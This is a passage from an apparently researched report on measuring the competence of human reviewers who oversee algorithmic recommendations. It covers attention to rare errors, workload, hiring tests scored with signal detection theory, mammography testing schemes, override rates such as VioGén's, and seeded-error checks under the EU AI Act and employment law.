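People may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each made about 1,420 searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked the participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds were wandering, and on the trials that contained a target, their minds wandered more if targets were rare. In some of the statistical models, rarity explained none of the misses once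 mind wandering was taken into account. Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that mind wandering accounts for much, but not all, of the effect of rarity.

The two explanations are not fully consistent, because wandering attention should also produce more false alarms, but false alarms usually fall when targets are rare. Still, both explain how the same person can do well in one setting and badly in another without a change in lasting ability.

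How long people have been monitoring also affects whether they notice failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a 30-minute flight simulation in which the automation failed once. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than when it happened in the last ten. In an earlier experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes people were much worse at noticing failures if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

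A reviewer's work is more like the searches for tools and tumours than like watching an instrument panel. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signal in classic vigilance experiments appears only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A benefits file also stays in view, so a reviewer who misses the award letter had the chance to read it.

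### When the system is usually right

For a reviewer, the rare target is a wrong recommendation. If a benefits system gets one claim in a hundred wrong, errors are about as rare for its reviewers as tools were for the searchers in the harder version of the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate output can be harder to verify because people disproportionately miss the few errors that remain.

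A more accurate system can leave claimants better off even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an update cuts the benefits system's errors from 40 in 1,000 claims to five, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The errors she misses then fall from 16 to three. Her lower catch rate makes her look less competent, although only the system has changed.

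A small study of people supervising AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), suggests that alertness can fade within a single task. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which are errors that triggered no warning. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. Participants who had missed a defect often remained highly confident.

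Not every experiment shows that reliability makes people less watchful. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, and detected failures about equally well on all three. However, each person watched the three displays together and may have formed one general level of trust. Even the most reliable display was wrong one time in 20, far more often than one in 200. Participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

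Reviewers also have an advantage over people looking for a T among Ls, because they can learn where errors are likely. Wrong recommendations may be rare among all claims but common among claims with a back-payment. A caseworker who knows this can slow down when she sees an award letter, so knowing the system should make up for some of the limits of attention, though none of these experiments tested that. A manager could also try to keep reviewers alert by inserting errors for them to find, but inserted test cases did no better than double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

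### A hundred reports a day

Beyond a certain workload, differences in attention between reviewers stop mattering. In the AEPD's example, a reviewer has to get through 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which allows less than three seconds a page, or under five minutes a report.

Someone who needs two minutes a page can read 240 pages in an eight-hour shift, which is fewer than two and a half reports. The organisation would need about 42 such people, or 21 exceptional readers who worked twice as fast. If only ten pages in each report mattered and a single reviewer somehow knew which, she would have 29 seconds for each of those pages, and no time to ask for a missing document or write down her reasons.

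The AEPD is right to distinguish workload from competence. To tell which caused a failure, an employer can ask whether the most capable reviewer available would also have failed with the same files and hours. If she would have, the employer has to change the working conditions. If ordinary colleagues catch the errors under those conditions, the employer has some reason to look at the individual. Pay and motivation do not remove the limit on how much a reviewer can process. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that even motivated supervisors have this limit.

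Under Article 26(2), the deployer is responsible whether the reviewer lacks competence or has an impossible workload, but the remedies differ. The deployer must train or replace a reviewer who lacks competence. If the workload is impossible, the deployer has failed to provide the "necessary support", and replacing the reviewer would not fix the breach. Under the GDPR, an impossible workload also makes the decision look solely automated, because nobody can consider all the relevant data at three seconds a page.

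The answer may decide whether a reviewer keeps his job. Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, lack of capability is a potentially fair reason for dismissal, and section 98 defines capability by "skill, aptitude, health or any other physical or mental quality". An employer that blames missed errors on the reviewer's poor concentration can try to rely on that section. If he missed them because he had to review 10,000 pages a day, whoever set the workload is at fault.

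Reviewers cause some lapses themselves. Sterz and colleagues list self-control as one of the conditions of effective oversight. A reviewer who arrives drunk has weakened that self-control, and the employer may not have been able to prevent it.

### Screening reviewers for mental ability

People differ in how well they find rare targets, so an employer might want to select those who stay alert. Peltier and Becker propose this for jobs such as baggage screening. They tested students' visual working memory, vigilance and control of attention, and measured personality with a short questionnaire. These measures and the students' scores on the same search task with common targets together explained just over half of the variation in how accurately the students searched for rare ones.

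An increase of one standard deviation in the search score predicted an improvement of 0.60 standard deviations in rare-target accuracy when the other measures stayed the same. The corresponding figures for memory, vigilance and attention were only 0.13 or 0.14. A sample of the task would therefore be a much better guide for an employer than a general test of mental ability.

General tests could also be discriminatory. An applicant with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) might do badly on a 15-minute vigilance test but review files well if she can take breaks. Working memory and mental speed decline on average with age, so a fixed pass mark could exclude more older applicants.

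In Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers rules that apply to everyone but put people with a protected characteristic, such as age or disability, at a particular disadvantage. The employer must show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 has a similar requirement. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to show that any test they use that tends to screen out disabled people is "job-related for the position in question" and consistent with business necessity.

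Protecting claimants from wrong refusals is clearly a legitimate aim. The benefits office would find it harder to show that a general vigilance test is proportionate when a test on sample files would probably predict performance better. Peltier and Becker's study would offer little support, because its participants were all between 18 and 24 and were looking for letters, not reading claims.

Even a relevant test can be unlawful if the employer insists on one format. In Government Legal Service v Brookes (2017), a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome had asked to give short written answers in a multiple-choice test of judgment. The employer refused, and she narrowly failed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding that the employer had discriminated against her. The employer was entitled to test whether candidates could make effective decisions, but it had not justified requiring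 her to answer by multiple choice.

A test that uses past benefit files and the same screen that reviewers use is easier to defend, because applicants who cannot find the errors there will probably miss them in real claims too. The employer must still make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, such as larger text or a quiet room. It will struggle to justify a test limit of five minutes per file if reviewers have 20 minutes at work.

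An employer that rejected everyone over 65, or everyone with a diagnosis of ADHD, would not be testing ability. Under section 2(3) of the Mental Capacity Act, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely by pointing to a person's age or appearance, or to a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. That rule was written for people deciding about their own lives, but it is sensible here too. An applicant who passes the file test with extra breaks will normally need those breaks on the job, and the deployer could reasonably count them as part of the support it must provide under Article 26(2).

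## How could a reviewer be tested before starting work?

When the benefits office hires a reviewer, it usually has only credentials to judge by, such as a professional registration, a course certificate or an exam result. These have some value as evidence, but none shows whether the person will notice a wrong recommendation.

A licence shows that a professional body judged the holder fit to practise and has not withdrawn its permission. For a doctor who reviews refusals of treatment, a licence is good evidence of domain knowledge, though it covers the whole profession and may not show knowledge of the specialty in question. It is not evidence of system knowledge, and many fields, including benefits casework, have no licence.

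A training certificate often shows only that someone finished a course. The doctors in Pakistan who did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI.

A written exam shows what a candidate knew on the day, but its questions also point to the facts that matter. A candidate who is asked how a back-payment of disability benefit affects the savings limit knows that the back-payment is relevant. A real file gives no such hint, so someone who answers the question correctly may still skip the award letter that mentions the back-payment.

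In a practical test, candidates decide past cases with the system's recommendations in front of them, and the office counts the recommendations they override. This is the only one of the four that samples the work itself. It is also the most expensive, and it covers fewer rules than an exam can, because a rule that affects one claim in a thousand may not come up. The office therefore has reason to keep a short exam for rare rules.

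*Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires radiographers who read mammograms for England's breast-screening programme to be professionally registered, train at an approved centre, continue their education, have their work audited and take part in external test schemes. Germany's programme requires a qualification before entry, a minimum number of cases and regular reassessment, according to *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*.

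### Checklists and tests

Certificates are attractive as proof because auditors can check them quickly. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect checks under Article 14 of the AI Act to fall somewhere between simple checklists and empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether overseers have learnt about their tendency to trust the output too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick all three boxes even if the reviewer confirms every output.

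In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues consider this better evidence but see several obstacles. Organisations need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret the study. The results may not transfer from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry about small businesses in particular, but warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

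One paper suggests combining a checklist with an empirical test, for example by adding the test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist may give a clear result for a certified reviewer who never overrides anything, and that reviewer would then not be tested. It would be safer to decide which reviewers to test by how much harm their mistakes could do. The paper argues a position and does not report a trial of either method. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, goes further and calls for testing, in each high-risk application, whether people use good advice and correct poor advice.

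A deployer could save money by running one such study on a group of reviewers and applying the result to everyone, but the group average would be a poor guide to a particular recruit's accuracy. Among the passport staff who worked with face recognition software, accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

### Building a test from past claims

Suppose the benefits office wants to test a caseworker before she starts reviewing recommendations. It collects closed claims she has never seen, removes the names, and runs them through the version of the system she will use. It doesn't reuse the original recommendations, because an older version may have made different mistakes. The claims should resemble the ordinary caseload. If the office took only claims that went to appeal, the test would contain hardly any wrongly granted claims, since people rarely appeal against money they should not have received.

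The office then sets the reference answers. Two experienced caseworkers could decide each claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should see the algorithm's recommendation, because automation bias may affect their answers. A tribunal's ruling is an even better reference answer, unless the tribunal relied on evidence missing from the original file.

The test also needs enough wrong recommendations. If the system errs in 1 per cent of claims, 200 claims chosen at random will contain about two errors, too few to measure how well a reviewer catches them. Suppose the office includes 40. These should be mistakes the system really made, because staff who invent errors will probably invent obvious ones. A more accurate system makes the test more expensive to build, because the office must check about 4,000 claims to find 40 errors if the system errs in 1 per cent of them,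 compared with about 1,000 if it errs in 4 per cent.

The candidate should get the claims in random order and not know how many recommendations are wrong. She should have the same screen, attachments and time as reviewers at work. At 20 minutes a file, 200 files take almost 67 hours, or more than eight working days. The office could make the test part of a paid induction, or use fewer files and accept a less certain result. If reviewers at work must write a justification for each override, she should write one in the test as well. Otherwise overriding takes less effort in the test than on the job, and she may do it more readily than she will at work.

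### Scoring the test

Suppose the candidate decides the 200 claims as follows.

| Candidate's decision | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 30 | 16 |
| Accept | 10 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

The reviewer catches 30 of the 40 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 75 per cent, and overrides 16 of the 160 correct ones, a false-override rate of 10 per cent. She decides 174 of the 200 claims correctly, or 87 per cent, but that figure is a poor guide to her ability because someone who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would score 80 per cent.

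The catch rate is just as misleading by itself, since anyone can reach 100 per cent by overriding everything. Signal detection theory uses the two rates together to measure separately how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (sensitivity) and how much evidence she wants before she overrides (the criterion). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study human oversight. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that applied it to people who checked information extracted by an AI system.

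The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. Wrong recommendations give stronger impressions on average, but some correct ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression is stronger than her criterion. If the impressions from correct and wrong recommendations each follow a normal curve, with the same spread, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities. In the calculation, z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For this candidate, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282.

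- Sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate) = 0.674 + 1.282 ≈ 1.96
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)] = −½ × (0.674 − 1.282) ≈ 0.30

The reviewer's sensitivity is 1.96, so the average impressions that wrong and correct recommendations make on her are almost two standard deviations apart. A sensitivity of zero would mean that she could not tell them apart. Her criterion is positive, so she leans towards accepting recommendations, whereas at zero she would be equally prone to accepting wrong ones and rejecting correct ones.

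Suppose a second candidate catches 36 of the 40 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 90 per cent, but also overrides 40 of the 160 correct ones, a false-override rate of 25 per cent. His sensitivity is again 1.96, but his criterion is −0.30. An office that looked only at catch rates would hire him, although he overrides more readily and is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

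The distinction also helps the office decide what to do about a poor score. A candidate with low sensitivity probably needs more knowledge or better information on the screen, while one with an unsuitable criterion may only need clearer instructions on when to override. A manager can unintentionally shift a reviewer's criterion, for example by demanding a written defence of every override.

Forty wrong recommendations are a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first candidate's catch rate runs from about 60 to 86 per cent, so she could be a mediocre reviewer or a very good one. With the same score on 160 wrong recommendations, the interval would still run from about 68 to 81 per cent. The interval for her false-override rate is narrower, from about 6 to 16 per cent, because the test contains more correct recommendations.

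### Setting the pass mark

Whether 75 and 10 per cent are good enough depends on how often the system is wrong. We assume that decisions have only two outcomes, such as grant or refuse, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. For now, we also assume that all errors are equally serious and that the reviewer has the same rates at work as in the test.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Without a reviewer, the share of wrong decisions is also e. The reviewer removes e × the catch rate and adds (1 − e) × the false-override rate. Review therefore reduces errors only if:

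e × catch rate > (1 − e) × false-override rate

For the first candidate, the result per 1,000 claims is:

| | System wrong in 20% of claims | System wrong in 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors she corrects | 150 | 37.5 |
| Errors she adds | 80 | 95 |
| Errors with review | 130 | about 108 |

The first candidate would prevent 70 errors with the weaker system and add about 58 with the better one. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, she would prevent roughly 24 to 116 errors with the weaker system and add roughly 13 to 102 with the better one, so chance in the test does not reverse either result. Her review makes no net difference when the system is wrong in just under 12 per cent of claims. The second candidate would add errors even with the weaker system, raising the total from 200 to 220.

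The condition also gives a pass mark. The catch rate must be more than (1 − e)/e times the false-override rate, where e is the share of claims the system gets wrong. If the system is wrong in 20 per cent of claims, the multiple is 4, so a candidate who catches 75 per cent of errors must keep her false-override rate below about 19 per cent. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of claims, the multiple is 19 and her limit is about 4 per cent. If it is wrong in 1 per cent, the multiple is 99 and her limit is about 0.8 per cent. A test with 160 correct recommendations cannot confirm a rate that low, because even a candidate who overrode none of them could have a true rate of around 2 per cent.

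Competence in this sense depends on the system under review. If the supplier improves the software, a reviewer who passed earlier may fall below the pass mark even though she works as well as before. This fits the requirement of "necessary" competence in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. It also means that a deployer that doesn't know its system's error rate cannot tell whether its reviewers are good enough.

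This pass mark is a minimum because it requires only that review be better than no review. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding aim, synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

A family wrongly refused housing benefit may lose its home, whereas a wrong payment costs the office some money. Suppose the candidate reviews only recommendations to refuse, and a wrong refusal does k times as much harm as a wrong payment. The condition becomes:

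k × e × catch rate > (1 − e) × false-override rate

When the system is wrong in 5 per cent of claims, the reviewer now does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a wrong payment (k > 2.5). If it is five times as bad, her review reduces the harm per 1,000 claims from 250 units to about 158, although it still more than doubles the number of errors.

A lender might weigh the errors the other way, with a bad loan costing it twice as much as turning away a good customer, so that k is one half. The same reviewer would then raise the lender's costs from 100 units to 105, even with the system that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. The refused applicant would be unlikely to accept that weighting, and statistics cannot settle whose costs should count. Whoever sets the pass mark has to choose k and should record the reason. For recommendations to approve, the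 costs of the two errors are swapped, so the office should score refusals and approvals separately.

### Will she do the same at work?

The assumption that both rates carry over from the test is doubtful. In the test one recommendation in five is wrong, but at work it may be one in twenty or one in a hundred. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, so they find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. The candidate will probably do the same at work.

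That might be an improvement. In the next table, her sensitivity stays at 1.96 and only the criterion changes. The stricter values are illustrative, not measured.

| Criterion | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors per 1,000 claims, system wrong in 20% | Errors per 1,000 claims, system wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, as in the test | 75% | 10% | 130 | 108 |
| 1.0 | 49% | 2.4% | 121 | 48 |
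| 1.5 | 30% | 0.7% | 145 | 41 |

With the better system, the reviewer helps most when she catches only 30 per cent of its errors, because most of her weaker suspicions are mistaken. Even then, she reduces errors only from 50 to 41. To do much better, she would need greater sensitivity, which probably means knowing more about where the system fails.

Nobody can tell from the test what criterion a reviewer will settle on for overriding decisions at work, and she may take time to settle on one. Peltier and Becker describe experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, and they also raised false alarms. A reviewer who has just taken a test containing many algorithmic errors may likewise override more decisions in her first week than a month later.

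The office could add a trial period in which the caseworker reviews live claims but her decisions have no effect. Similarly, under the NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, trainee mammogram readers can enter their opinions on real cases, but the software excludes those opinions when it determines the outcome. A trial period would show how often the caseworker overrides the algorithm at the real error rate. It would contain too few errors for a good estimate of the share she catches, so the office would still need the test.

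### How British mammogram readers are tested

For more than 30 years, the UK's PERFORMS scheme (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) has tested people who read breast-screening images. It measures how well they read the images rather than how well they review a machine's recommendations, but its organisers have had to solve many of the same problems.

Each set contains 60 difficult cases, including far more cancers than readers see at work. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how the organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose the cases from an anonymised pool of mammograms supplied by screening centres. They take the location of each cancer from biopsy reports, and in 2023 an expert rechecked all 328 malignant lesions. They include a mammogram as normal only if the woman's next one, three years later,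 was also normal. Readers examine the images at their own screening centres and get feedback on each case after finishing the set.

*Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that all British breast screening readers must take part in PERFORMS, which issues new case sets twice a year. PERFORMS checks readers who are already working, and it discourages trainees from taking part because they would inevitably score poorly. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new participants correctly recalled about 73 per cent of the women who needed further tests, compared with 86 per cent for 726 more experienced readers.

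Radiographers training to read mammograms take a separate test early in their training and again towards the end, according to PERFORMS's *The IMPROVE Scheme*. The second time, they must reach a pass mark both for the cancers they find and for the healthy women they correctly send home. This test is the closer model for the benefits office because candidates take it before they work independently and cannot pass by recalling every woman.

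Chen and colleagues write that the PERFORMS test accurately reflects how people read mammograms in practice. That seems too strong for individual scores. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, test scores and results at work were positively correlated, but only at 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recall rates. This means that differences in test scores account for about 3 per cent of the variation in cancer detection at work. The true relationship is probably stronger, because results at work are themselves unreliable. For example, someone who is the first to read 1,500 women's mammograms in a year will detect only about a dozen cancers.

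The scheme is better at identifying weak readers. The 56 readers who had scored exceptionally low on at least one test set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women at work, against 7.9 for the others. The benefits office could reasonably use a similar test to turn away the weakest candidates, but it should not give much weight to a difference of a few points between two candidates who passed.

PERFORMS identifies weak readers by comparing them with their peers. In an international trial, 2.7 per cent of participants were extremely poor at detecting cancer and 1.8 per cent were extremely poor at returning healthy women to routine screening (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025, *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*). England now has a similar compulsory test, PERFECTS, for radiologists who read lung scans. According to *Ensuring radiology reporting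 quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, the test distinguishes mild from severe outliers by their distance from the average, and severe outliers may have to retake it.

A pass mark based on the system's error rate would suit the benefits office better than comparison with peers, because it doesn't depend on how well the other caseworkers perform or how many there are. If all the caseworkers confirmed nearly everything, none of them would stand out. The office would also have too few caseworkers to set an accurate threshold by comparing them. Dong, Chen and Gale (2011), in *Early identification of substandard breast screening performers*, repeatedly drew groups of between four and 50 readers from the PERFORMS results, calculated a threshold for poor performance from each group, and found that smaller groups gave less accurate thresholds.

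### Disputed answers

A biopsy usually settles whether a woman had cancer, but a benefits office has no equally decisive check when the law leaves room for judgment. For example, two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant made reasonable efforts to find a cheaper flat, and having a third break the tie doesn't make the answer correct.

The office can leave disputed claims out of the test, but the test will then be easier than the job. If it accepts either answer, those claims no longer help to separate good candidates from bad ones. It might do best to include a few disputed claims without scoring them and ask candidates to explain their decisions. An assessor could then see whether they considered the right evidence.

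Mistakes in the reference answers can also penalise good candidates. If eight of the 160 recommendations the office treats as correct are wrong, a candidate who never makes a mistake will override all eight and receive a false-override rate of 5 per cent. When a candidate scores badly, the office should therefore reopen the files on which the candidate and the reference answer disagree before drawing a conclusion.

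A reviewer's ability to detect unfairness is even harder to score because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A lender might want equal refusal rates for all men and women, or only for men and women who are equally likely to repay. These standards can conflict, so a reviewer who is right under one may be wrong under the other.

### Coaching to the test

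People prepare for a test that decides who gets a job. If the office reuses its 200 claims, colleagues will tell candidates which ones to watch for. Using new claims for each test solves that problem, but the office has to find another 40 genuine errors each time.

Preparing for a test can be legitimate, because people also learn by practising on realistic cases. Australian radiologists practise on yearly sets of 60 mammograms through a programme called BREAST. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which regular annual practice raised their diagnostic performance by up to 30 per cent. Some of that gain may come from getting used to the format, which would not help patients.

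Practice can also move the criterion without improving sensitivity. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that do not need further investigation. Chen and colleagues compared the test rounds before and after it for 317 of the participating readers, and found that these readers recalled significantly fewer cases afterwards. That is an improvement if they became better at recognising healthy tissue, but they will miss more cancers if they only became more reluctant to recall anyone. The recall rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so the benefits office should calculate both sensitivity and the criterion before and after any training.

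The office should also test candidates on some kinds of error that its training leaves out, and score these separately. Suppose half of the 40 wrong recommendations in the test involve back-payments, which the training covered at length, and the other half involve errors it left out. A candidate who catches 18 of the 20 back-payment errors and only two of the others has an overall catch rate of 50 per cent, but she has mainly learnt to look for back-payments.

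## How could a reviewer's competence be measured on the job?

The benefits office can score a test because it already knows the right answers. At work, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so the office needs another way to tell whether the caseworker it hired still catches the wrong ones. Most organisations start with the share of recommendations that a reviewer overrides, which their software already records.

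### The override rate

Suppose two caseworkers, Ines and Tom, each review 1,000 claims, and the system is wrong in 50 of them. Each overrides 50 recommendations, so both have an override rate of 5 per cent.

| | Ines | Tom | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 10 | 45 | 50 |
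| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 90 | 50 |

Ines removes more than half of the errors, while Tom leaves claimants worse off than they would be without review. A manager who looked only at the override rate would think them equally good. The consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting overrides, but only as a starting point for further investigation.

A reviewer's override rate limits how many errors they can have corrected. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who overrides 10 recommendations has corrected at most 10 of the errors, or 20 per cent. If the office knows that the system makes mistakes and a caseworker overrides nothing in thousands of files, the review is failing to correct them.

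The fault may not be the caseworker's, however. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they rarely changed it because they feared punishment. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The low override rate is therefore better evidence of how much authority the advisers had than of how skilled they were.

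The benefits office could learn much more by reopening the files that a caseworker overrode. Under the assumptions behind the pass mark, review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right, and the office can check this from 50 files instead of 1,000. Ines was right in 40 of her 50 overrides and Tom in five. However, the check doesn't count the errors a caseworker accepted, so someone who overrides only one claim a year, and does so correctly, would get a perfect score.

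### VioGén and the 95 per cent

The best-known acceptance rate in this field comes from VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the protection she gets. The EDPS writes that an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, and therefore asks whether they exercise their own judgment.

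The audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona and did not measure it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, never got access to the data held by Spain's Interior Ministry. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, cites the same work for the figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a study from 2014. The ministry has introduced a new assessment protocol three times since 2014.

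*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the Times's own investigation found an acceptance rate of about 95 per cent. The article does not explain how the Times arrived at this number, so it could be a more recent measurement or the old figure again.

Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how well officers judge risk. Ines and Tom both accepted 95 per cent of recommendations. If VioGén assigned the wrong level in 5 per cent of cases and officers changed exactly those, their review was perfect. If it was wrong in 20 per cent, they missed at least three-quarters of the errors.

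The rules on overriding make the figure even harder to interpret. Eticas reports that officers can raise the level but not lower it. The ministry's 2018 book mentions no such limit and says officers who disagree assign whatever level they consider appropriate and give reasons. The current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, explicitly allows officers only to raise the level. An officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the software counts that as acceptance.

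Officers can also influence the result without overriding it, because they supply the answers. Under the current protocol, they can redo the first questionnaire as often as necessary until they send the police report to the judge, within a 72-hour limit. Suppose an officer distrusts a low score, goes back to a witness and changes a "not known" to a "yes". If the level rises, she has corrected the assessment, but the log shows that she agreed with the system. Much of an officer's competence probably lies in this earlier work, which an override rate doesn't measure.

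The 2025 protocol also removed the lowest level, "no appreciable risk". Officers no longer need to raise some women from that level to "low", as they used to, so the override rate could fall even if their judgment has not changed.

A change in the rate can be more informative if the system stays the same. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when their workload grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. If the scores were no more accurate than before, the officers were presumably checking them less.

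### Seeded errors

To find out what reviewers miss, the office needs some cases whose answers it already knows. It can create them by seeding errors, which means placing cases with a recommendation it knows is wrong among a caseworker's ordinary files. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests that organisations repeat it regularly.

Airports have measured screeners' competence on the job for years with software called Threat Image Projection (TIP). While a screener inspects the X-ray of a real bag, the software may add a pre-recorded image of a gun or a bomb. She gets a message when she finds the projected threat, when she fails to react to it in time, and when she raises an alarm over a bag with no projected threat. TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the American airport security agency, describes daily use of the software to evaluate individual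 officers and shape their training.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, warns that airports rely on these scores although researchers have done little to confirm their reliability and validity. Data from one European airport are encouraging on both. Over four years, 728 screeners there saw almost 1.2 million projected threats. About 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten on average. A reliability of 0.7 means that about 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between screeners, and the rest is chance. The scores also predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

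Reliability at the airport grew with the number of threats as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If r is the reliability of a single case, the reliability of n cases is:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A reliability of 0.7 for 100 cases implies an r of about 0.023. With only 20 cases, reliability would be about 0.32, so chance would account for most of the differences between reviewers' scores. The figures for benefit claims would be different, since they depend on how much caseworkers differ, but 20 cases would probably still be too few.

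A year of seeded errors can give only a rough estimate of one caseworker's catch rate. Suppose the office plants an error in one of every 200 files, so that a caseworker who reviews 4,000 files a year meets 20 seeded errors. If she catches 15, her catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 53 to 89 per cent. A colleague who catches 11 of 20 may be just as good. If she caught 75 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 66 and 82 per cent, but she would need five years to meet that many seeded errors, and her skill might change in the meantime.

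The office could seed more files, but 100 a year would outnumber the 40 real errors she meets if the system is wrong in 1 per cent of claims. People search differently when errors are common, so she would probably override the system more readily than she would without the seeding. Measuring the whole team is easier. If ten caseworkers each review 20 seeded errors and together catch 150 of the 200, the interval for their combined rate runs from 69 to 80 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether review works in this office, but not which caseworkers need retraining.

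Small numbers also limit research on newer AI systems. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three planted errors per doctor were enough to compare two groups, but not to judge any one doctor. The trial also did not test what happens when an employer plants errors for months.

The difficulty of the seeded cases matters as well as their number. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find, and taking into account how hard each image is. A gun lying flat in a half-empty bag is easier to see than one standing on end behind a laptop. In the benefits office, a caseworker who happened to get 20 obvious back-payments would score better than an equally good colleague who got 20 obscure ones.

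The EDPS says TIP keeps people attentive because the threats are unpredictable and the feedback is immediate. That is plausible, but the airport data show only that TIP can identify good screeners, not that it makes screeners better.

### Keeping seeded errors away from claimants

A seeded error in a benefits office can do harm if it is made by altering a live claim, whereas a projected gun disappears when the screener presses a button, and the passenger never knows about it. Suppose the office changes the recommendation on a valid claim from "grant" to "refuse". If the caseworker misses the error, only the software that holds back seeded files can stop the wrong refusal from going out. With 200 seeded errors a year and a catch rate of 75 per cent, caseworkers would miss 50. Even if the software never fails, the claimants may wait longer for their money.

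The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations might plant misleading data as well as misleading outputs to test reviewers. Planting false data in a live file, such as a false bank balance, is riskier than planting a false output because another official may open the file and act on it. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate.

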